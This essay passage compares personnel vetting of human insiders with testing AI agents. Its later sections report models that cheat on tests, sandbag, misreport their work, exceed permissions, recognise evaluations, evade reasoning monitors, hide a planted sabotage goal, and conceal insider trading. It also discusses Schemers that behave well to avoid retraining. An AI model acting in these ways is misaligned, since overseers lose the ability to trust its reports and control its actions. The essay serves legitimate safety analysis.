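If she thinks the chance of being caught is 20%, she must stand to lose more than $1 million to be deterred, counting her future pay, her reputation and the value she puts on staying out of prison. If she thinks the chance is 40%, the threshold falls to $500,000.

Deferred pay increases what an employee would lose if she were caught betraying her employer. The employer could hold back $10,000 of her pay each year and release the total after five years of good conduct. Near the end of that period she would risk an extra $50,000, but at a 20% chance of being caught this adds only $10,000 to the expected cost of betrayal. If she would already lose $1 million if caught, raising the chance of being caught from 20% to 30% adds $100,000. Better detection is therefore likely to deter more than deferred pay does, at least for well-paid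 staff. Deferred pay also makes honest employees wait for their money and trust the employer to hand it over.

In a stricter version, the employee puts up her own money as a bond and forfeits it if she misbehaves. Few people could afford a bond large enough to outweigh a $200,000 bribe. The more common fidelity bond is an insurance policy that compensates an employer when staff steal. American law requires this cover for most people who handle a pension plan's money. It does little to deter a thief, because the insurer pays for the loss, though it may try to recover the money from her. Insurance can also replace stolen cash, but it can't undo the harm of a drawing reaching a foreign air force.

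Prosecution can bring a much heavier loss, though a less certain one. In ACFE's study, employers referred 54% of cases to the police, and 72% of those ended in a conviction, so about 39% of all the cases did. The study includes only discovered frauds, so the chance of conviction across all frauds must be lower.

Deterrence depends on how likely a potential insider thinks they are to be caught. Martin and Mercer note that some organisations publicise their defences to make would-be insiders feel vulnerable to detection. As with the polygraph, part of the effect depends on reputation, but access logs and alert colleagues do catch people, so the publicity can be truthful. Threats and rewards still have little effect on someone like Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction, or on someone who does not expect to survive the act.

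### Whether the controls reduce losses

For each of 18 common controls, ACFE compared organisations that had the control when the fraud took place with organisations that did not. The table shows six of these controls.

| Control | Share of organisations that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 |
| Automated monitoring of data | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 |
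| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 |

All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, and most with quicker detection, but these correlations do not prove that the controls caused the improvement. A code of conduct, for example, is unlikely to halve losses by itself. It is more likely that the few organisations without one are badly run in other ways, and the same could be true of those that skip reviews and audits. Size alone probably explains little of the difference, because median losses were similar in small and large organisations.

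Another problem is that the sample contains only frauds that somebody found. An organisation that monitors its data may notice small thefts that others miss, which lowers its median loss even if its staff steal just as much. But a control that prevents a fraud leaves no case to count, so the study could also underestimate some controls. A company with many branches could get better evidence by introducing surprise audits in half of them, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' losses a few years later.

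Some of these measures are still worth adopting on weak evidence because they cost little and it is easy to understand how they work. When an employee has to take a two-week holiday, for example, somebody else does the job, and a fraud that needs daily attention may come to light.

### Scientists and dangerous pathogens

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several Americans, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. In 2008 the Justice Department announced that it had intended to charge a scientist at a federal laboratory, but he had died first. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to ensure that people who handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it lists as especially dangerous, could be trusted.

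One option was a compulsory national reliability programme like those for people who work with nuclear and chemical weapons. These programmes can include psychological and medical examinations, drug tests, polygraphs, credit checks and formal monitoring by supervisors and colleagues. The existing check on scientists was much narrower and mainly covered crimes, drug use, links to terrorism, immigration status and some mental health history.

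The case for a national programme was that investigators had blamed an insider for the attack, and that an insider could do enormous harm. Psychological tests can detect serious mental illness, and the nuclear industry, airlines and some high-security laboratories already used them.

In May 2009 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against a national personnel reliability program for scientists who work with select agents, the germs and toxins the government regulates as most dangerous. It had found little evidence that the extra tests could identify a dangerous scientist, and no objective way to turn the results into a decision. A credit check, for example, is hard to interpret when the staff range from indebted students to tenured professors. The board also feared that intrusive rules would push talented researchers into other fields or move the research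 abroad, leaving the country less able to respond to an epidemic. Isolating the remaining scientists from their colleagues might also increase the danger. Controls designed for plutonium don't suit germs well, because most select agents occur in nature and a tiny sample can be grown into a large one.

The board preferred to strengthen the existing check, make the FBI's six-monthly searches permanent and build a culture in which people report worrying behaviour. It also wanted a shorter or tiered list of select agents, so that the strictest controls would apply only to the most dangerous ones. Laboratories could still set up their own reliability programmes. There was little support for a two-person rule at the NSABB public consultation that spring.

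The board had good reason to doubt the tests, but it held its own preference to a lower standard. It rejected psychological screening for lack of evidence, then recommended engaged leadership and a culture of responsibility largely because the people it consulted said these worked best. That choice is partly defensible because changing a culture costs little. The argument that the risk must be small because attacks have been rare is weaker, since one successful release of a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than every earlier attack combined. However, the size of the danger doesn't make the tests more accurate. In 2012 the government took a middle course, placing the most dangerous agents in a top tier and requiring laboratories to assess the people with access to them, both beforehand and while they worked there.

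### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, alone in the cockpit, deliberately crashed it in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot left, a member of the cabin crew could step in, who couldn't fly the aircraft but could let the pilot back in or call for help. EASA also told airlines to assess any new risks the change created.

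The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected in a position paper, ECA (2016), that regulators had responded to an extremely rare event without properly assessing threats and risks. Such crashes are indeed rare. Namibian investigators had blamed a captain alone at the controls for the loss of a Mozambican airliner in 2013, but airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year. A rule that applies to all those flights can easily cause harm itself, for example by giving more people access to the controls.

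EASA (2016) surveyed opinion on how well the recommendation was working, and that July it relaxed its advice so that airlines could assess their own risks and decide whether to keep two people in the cockpit. AirlineGeeks' *EASA Releases New Advisory On Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* reports that EASA also advised airlines to set up crew support programmes and review their psychological and security screening. Australia's regulator followed the same approach, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

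The new advice gave more weight to preventing a crisis in a pilot's life from becoming a danger to passengers. A pilot who can get treatment without losing her career has less reason to hide an illness, and support helps many pilots who would never harm anybody. But support programmes depend on pilots coming forward, and screening has trouble predicting rare events, as it does elsewhere, whereas having a second person in the cockpit does not depend on predicting which pilot is dangerous.

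On 18 May 2026 EASA (2026) restored two people in the cockpit as its preferred approach. Its reason, which differs from the one that prompted the rule in 2015, was that a pilot left alone might become incapacitated and the aircraft could then go out of control. Pilots fall ill far more often than they crash aircraft on purpose, so this reason is less open to the objection that the rule responds to a freak event. Having two people in the cockpit remains a recommendation, and airlines still have to weigh it against the cost and risk of bringing somebody else in.

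## Applying the comparison to AI systems

The aircraft-parts company could give part of the database job to an AI agent, a program that types commands, reads the results and continues until the task is finished. Most agents run on a large language model, which developers build by adjusting a vast network of numbers until it predicts text well, then adjusting it further until it gives useful answers. To maintain the databases, the agent would need much the same access as the administrator, so the company would again want to know whether it can do the work and whether it will follow its instructions when nobody is checking.

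Martin and Mercer think personnel security can help with AI systems. Their definition of an insider still works if "entity" replaces "person". They judge that integrity, competence and consistency carry over from people to AI reasonably well, but that good intentions carry over less clearly.

Two early essays had already compared training a model with judging a stranger. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no CVs or references to go on. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or Schemers, who want the company's money and power for themselves. If the child asks applicants for plans, the best-sounding one may be terrible. If the child picks the adult whose decisions are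 most like an eight-year-old's, the company will probably fail. A trial period favours whoever makes the child happiest, and a Schemer can do that as well as a Saint.

The child stands for the developers, who score a model's attempts and adjust it millions of times to score higher. This selects for good results without showing what produces them. Cotra also describes a simpler failure, in which developers train a program to recognise an invented object from examples that all happen to be red. Such programs tend to learn the colour where a person would learn the shape, and developers cannot tell from the training examples which one a program has learned.

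Cotra's essay appeared on Cold Takes, a blog run by Holden Karnofsky, who applied the same worry to testing in 2022. His *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars, which behave in a test crash much as they do on the road. Karnofsky names one difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed clean because he hid his doping well. He names another after King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. Both essays were mainly about systems far more capable than those of their time, so there was little evidence for their arguments. Researchers can now test parts of those arguments.

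The steps the company took with its administrator have these rough equivalents.

| Step for a person | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Ability test | Standard sets of problems, and long tasks with a checkable result |
| Honesty questionnaire | The same kind of questionnaire |
| Interview | Staged situations in which misconduct would help |
| CV, references and records | The developer's documentation, the training data and reports of past incidents |
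| Polygraph | Reading the model's written reasoning or its internal activity |
| Probation | Release in stages, starting inside a sealed computer system |

### Ability tests and cheating

The company can give the agent the same damaged database that it gave the administrator and see whether the repair works. METR, a research group that tests AI models, sums up a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

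If testers count a cheated attempt as a success, they credit the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the problem honestly if the shortcut had been closed. An employer has the same difficulty when an applicant uses a chatbot on a home test. In both cases, the remedy is to close the shortcuts and test again. Until testers do that, the ability score depends partly on conduct.

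Low scores are also less trustworthy. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by the safety-testing company Apollo Research with OpenAI, lists deliberate underperformance among the covert behaviours it found in leading models. This matters most when a developer hopes for a low score, for example on a test of whether a model can break into computers. Ability is still easier to test than conduct when the score is high and somebody has ruled out cheating, because a model that repairs a database by permitted means has shown that it can.

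### Questionnaires

Several teams have given AI models psychological questionnaires designed for people, then observed how the models behaved. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers about personality and self-control with their behaviour in tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and readiness to give way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the possible links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable but gave way to users hardly any more often.

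*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reported a similar result for tests of sexism, racism and morality. Scores correlated weakly or even negatively with the models' behaviour, and they were unreliable when the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order.

One objection is that these questionnaires describe people, and models may differ from one another in other ways. To address this, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were very consistent and grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of the models' ordinary writing, and 151 people rated some of them for the same traits.

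The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings of them was .09. By the earlier conversion formula, a model whose self-report puts it in the top half on a trait has a 53% chance of being in the top half on the raters' scores. Caution was one of the clearest failures. Raters saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' self-reports correlated −.14 with those ratings. Self-reported wordiness correlated .40 with the ratings but barely predicted how many words a model wrote. With only 25 models, each of these figures is uncertain, but the average is unlikely to be above about .18, and the lowest comparable figure for people is .29.

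In some conditions, questions about a specific task predict a model's behaviour better than general personality questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across three tasks, on risk, honesty and yielding to other people's opinions, stated intentions and behaviour correlated at .40, about as strongly as they do in people, while answers to general personality questions predicted almost nothing.

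But a model produces each reply from all the text in the conversation so far, including its own answers to the questionnaire. When the researchers gave the task in a separate conversation, the link between answers and behaviour held for some behaviours but collapsed for yielding to opinions. They also found that asking a model to evaluate a policy tended to make it adopt the policy. If the company asks its agent whether it intends to leave the drawings alone, the question may work partly as an instruction, but one that is useful only until the conversation ends.

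Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked inside four small models to find out why self-reports and behaviour can differ. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it works. Patterns made from descriptions of personality, including descriptions of risk-takers, changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed their behaviour in card and balloon games in none of 40. Patterns made from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons and had little effect on the answers. The researchers could combine the two kinds of pattern to make a model report more caution while it took more risks.

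Applicants usually fake integrity tests because they want the job. In these experiments, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions can be explained without assuming a wish to deceive, because the two depended on largely separate internal patterns. Warnings and forced-choice formats would not fix that mismatch. Larger models may differ from the four in this study, and nobody has run the experiments on theft or sabotage.

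### Staged situations that a model may recognise

Developers can test a model in situations where nobody seems to be watching, which employers can hardly do with applicants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it declines to exploit a trap left open during hard hacking problems, and how it deals with a user when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also simulated its staff's coding work to forecast misbehaviour, and had the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research run their own tests.

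The weakness of staged tests is that a model may recognise them. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to follow written rules against secretly breaking instructions, then tested them in 26 kinds of situation, many of them unlike the training. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In further experiments, the researchers altered o3's reasoning and found that thinking about a test made covert rule-breaking less likely.

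The models did not mention a test in about 95% of cases, so stated recognition cannot explain most of the improvement. Unstated recognition might explain more. The researchers also compared early and late versions of another OpenAI model from an experimental training run meant only to improve its abilities. Mentions of being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, so recognition can grow without any safety training.

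If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, how much this distorts the results depends on how often it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does.

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate is 4.0%, which is tolerably close to the true rate of 5%. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate is 0.25%, a twentieth of the true rate. Nobody knows the full share, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

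The problem is getting worse as models become more aware that they are being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). But in 2025 Apollo Research found that models often misjudged the purpose of a test, and sometimes misbehaved even after guessing it correctly.

Karnofsky suggested that if training only teaches a model to behave when it might get caught, frequent hidden audits of its real work could keep it behaving. The company could mix planted tasks into the agent's ordinary queue, including some that offer a chance to copy the drawings. These audits would not help with Karnofsky's King Lear problem, in which the model reaches a position where being caught no longer matters.

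### Documents and past conduct

Martin and Mercer compare a model card, a developer's description of a model's purpose and test results, to a CV. A model's country of origin is loosely like a person's nationality. Its training data is the nearest equivalent to a person's bad company or large debts, since corrupt data may bring extra risk. Models have no criminal records, but a public body such as the AI Security Institute could keep a register of their misconduct.

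The company learns less from these documents than it would from a person's. The model card serves as the CV, but it is partly an advertisement because the developer who writes it also sells the model. A scored life-history form would also be hard to build, because there are too few models to compare and developers replace them quickly.

A reference, however, can be better evidence about a model than about a person. If another manufacturer has used the same model on its databases for six months, the company would get an exact copy of the model that manufacturer used. The evidence loses much of its value when the developer updates the model. Martin and Mercer warn that an update can introduce new risks if developers do not examine it as closely as the original. The model's instructions can also get worse over time as well-meaning staff keep editing them.

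### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives testers evidence that polygraph examiners lack. Apollo Research asked o3 to mark a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming, and told it that OpenAI would not release the model if anyone discovered the underperformance. In rare cases, o3 accepted in its written reasoning the developers' claim that nobody could check it, then knowingly gave the transcript a clean mark. A false claim about monitoring can therefore expose a model's dishonesty, much as a fake polygraph can draw out confessions.

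A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches an answer. Martin and Mercer point out that the reasoning is further predicted text, but add that people's explanations of their own decisions may be no more accurate. Apollo Research found that it could run to many pages, in odd vocabulary, without a clear conclusion. It may also become less useful. OpenAI found, as quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

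Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Karnofsky thought it would be much harder for a model to arrange its internals misleadingly than to behave misleadingly. The steering experiments are a reason for caution here as well, because a pattern that appears to represent "risk-taker" may affect only what a model reports about itself.

The largest advantage of testing models over polygraphing people is that researchers can plant a fault themselves, so they know for certain which models have it. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then tested whether the rule-following training removed it. The training largely suppressed the goal, but when they probed further, they still found cases where the model acted on it. Researchers could test any proposed lie detector for models on planted faults like this one. However, a planted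 goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, just as a staged theft differs from espionage.

### Probation and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI now releases models in stages that resemble probation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage in sealed systems without live internet access, then use by OpenAI staff, then release to customers, with a safety review before each step. The company monitors the models most closely when they use tools. It tightened these controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

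*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it was less likely to give up before finishing, but it also turned to outside tools and services, sometimes unsafely. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still respect its limits. The model's persistence may have made it both better at complex tasks and more likely to act unsafely.

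The decision is evidence that tests of conduct can catch some faults, since a model that recognised every test and behaved well in it would have passed. It does not show how many faults such tests miss. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on honest reporting, among other points.

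### Copies, repetition and the lack of a career

A tester can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs. If the chance of misconduct in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, so after 3,000 clean trials a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of misconduct is below about 1 in 1,000. An employer could not test an applicant 3,000 times and erase her memory after each test. But the bound applies only to situations like those in the trials, and a model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is not being tested would produce the same clean record if it recognised every trial as a test.

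In other respects a model is harder to vet than a person. It has no history before training for an investigator to examine, so the earliest evidence about it is behaviour that its developers were already scoring.

An AI system has no salary, reputation or freedom to lose, so nobody knows what would deter it. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might tamper with it. Threatening to retrain a model could backfire if Cotra is right that some models, which she calls Schemers, behave well in training to avoid being changed.

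Using many copies of one model changes the risk of betrayal, because the copies share the same dispositions. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a person in a sensitive job would betray the employer, and the same chance that a model is disposed to do so. Among 1,000 people who decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one would betray the employer, though most of the others would probably be honest. Among 1,000 copies of the model, there is a 99.9% chance that none has the disposition and a 0.1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of traitors is one in both cases, but an employer can survive one traitor far more easily than 1,000.

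In practice, copies of a model do not all act alike, because they receive different instructions and see different things. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined a single attack. Even so, a two-person rule gives little protection if the second person is another copy of the same model. Martin and Mercer propose having models from different vendors check one another.

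That would help only if the vendors' models have different faults. Contreras used models from three developers as judges, and barred each from rating models made by its own developer. On one trait, general helpfulness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings of the same writing. The sample is small and the result tentative, but it suggests that models may share a view of good conduct that people do not. On a related question, Cotra reports that optimists expect developers to be able to reward models for exposing one another, while pessimists expect capable Schemers to cooperate with one another instead.

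### The case against the analogy

Many critics think the comparison depends on treating a program as a person. Cotra notes that optimists about AI find her categories of Saints, Sycophants and Schemers too anthropomorphic. They expect advanced models to work more like tools, act out of habit, or have goals limited to the task at hand.

Martin and Mercer accept much of this, although they make the comparison themselves. They hold that language models lack consciousness and self-awareness in the human sense, so a misleading answer is not a sign that a model intends to deceive. In one experiment, a model trading shares acted on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. Martin and Mercer explain this by saying that the model pursued the goal its instructions set, which was to make money, although the instructions also hinted at disapproval of insider trading. They also find the idea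 of a model's personality "somewhat dubious", because instructions shape so much of what it does.

If these critics are right, questionnaires and interviews have no purpose, because there is no settled character for them to reveal. The correlation of .09 supports the critics on this point. Staged tests would still be useful, because the company cares whether the agent copies the drawings, whatever the reason. A test can also mislead when the thing being tested has no motives. Karnofsky cites Volkswagen, whose engines switched on their emissions controls only in the laboratory and gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers built that switch deliberately, but training could produce a similar one in a model without anybody intending it.

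Besides a switch, Cotra's Schemers need a goal that lasts beyond the task and a plan to hide it. In 2025 Apollo Research found no evidence that models were pursuing long-term goals of their own. The models' covert actions were mostly reactions to the immediate situation, which fits the critics' view.

Later results are less reassuring. In July 2026 Apollo Research reported that the training that developers use for commercial models makes the models seek reward more, which is closer to the behaviour of a Sycophant than a Schemer. In October it reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. This is one step in Cotra's account of how a Schemer could arise, but a model that sometimes does so may never act on it.
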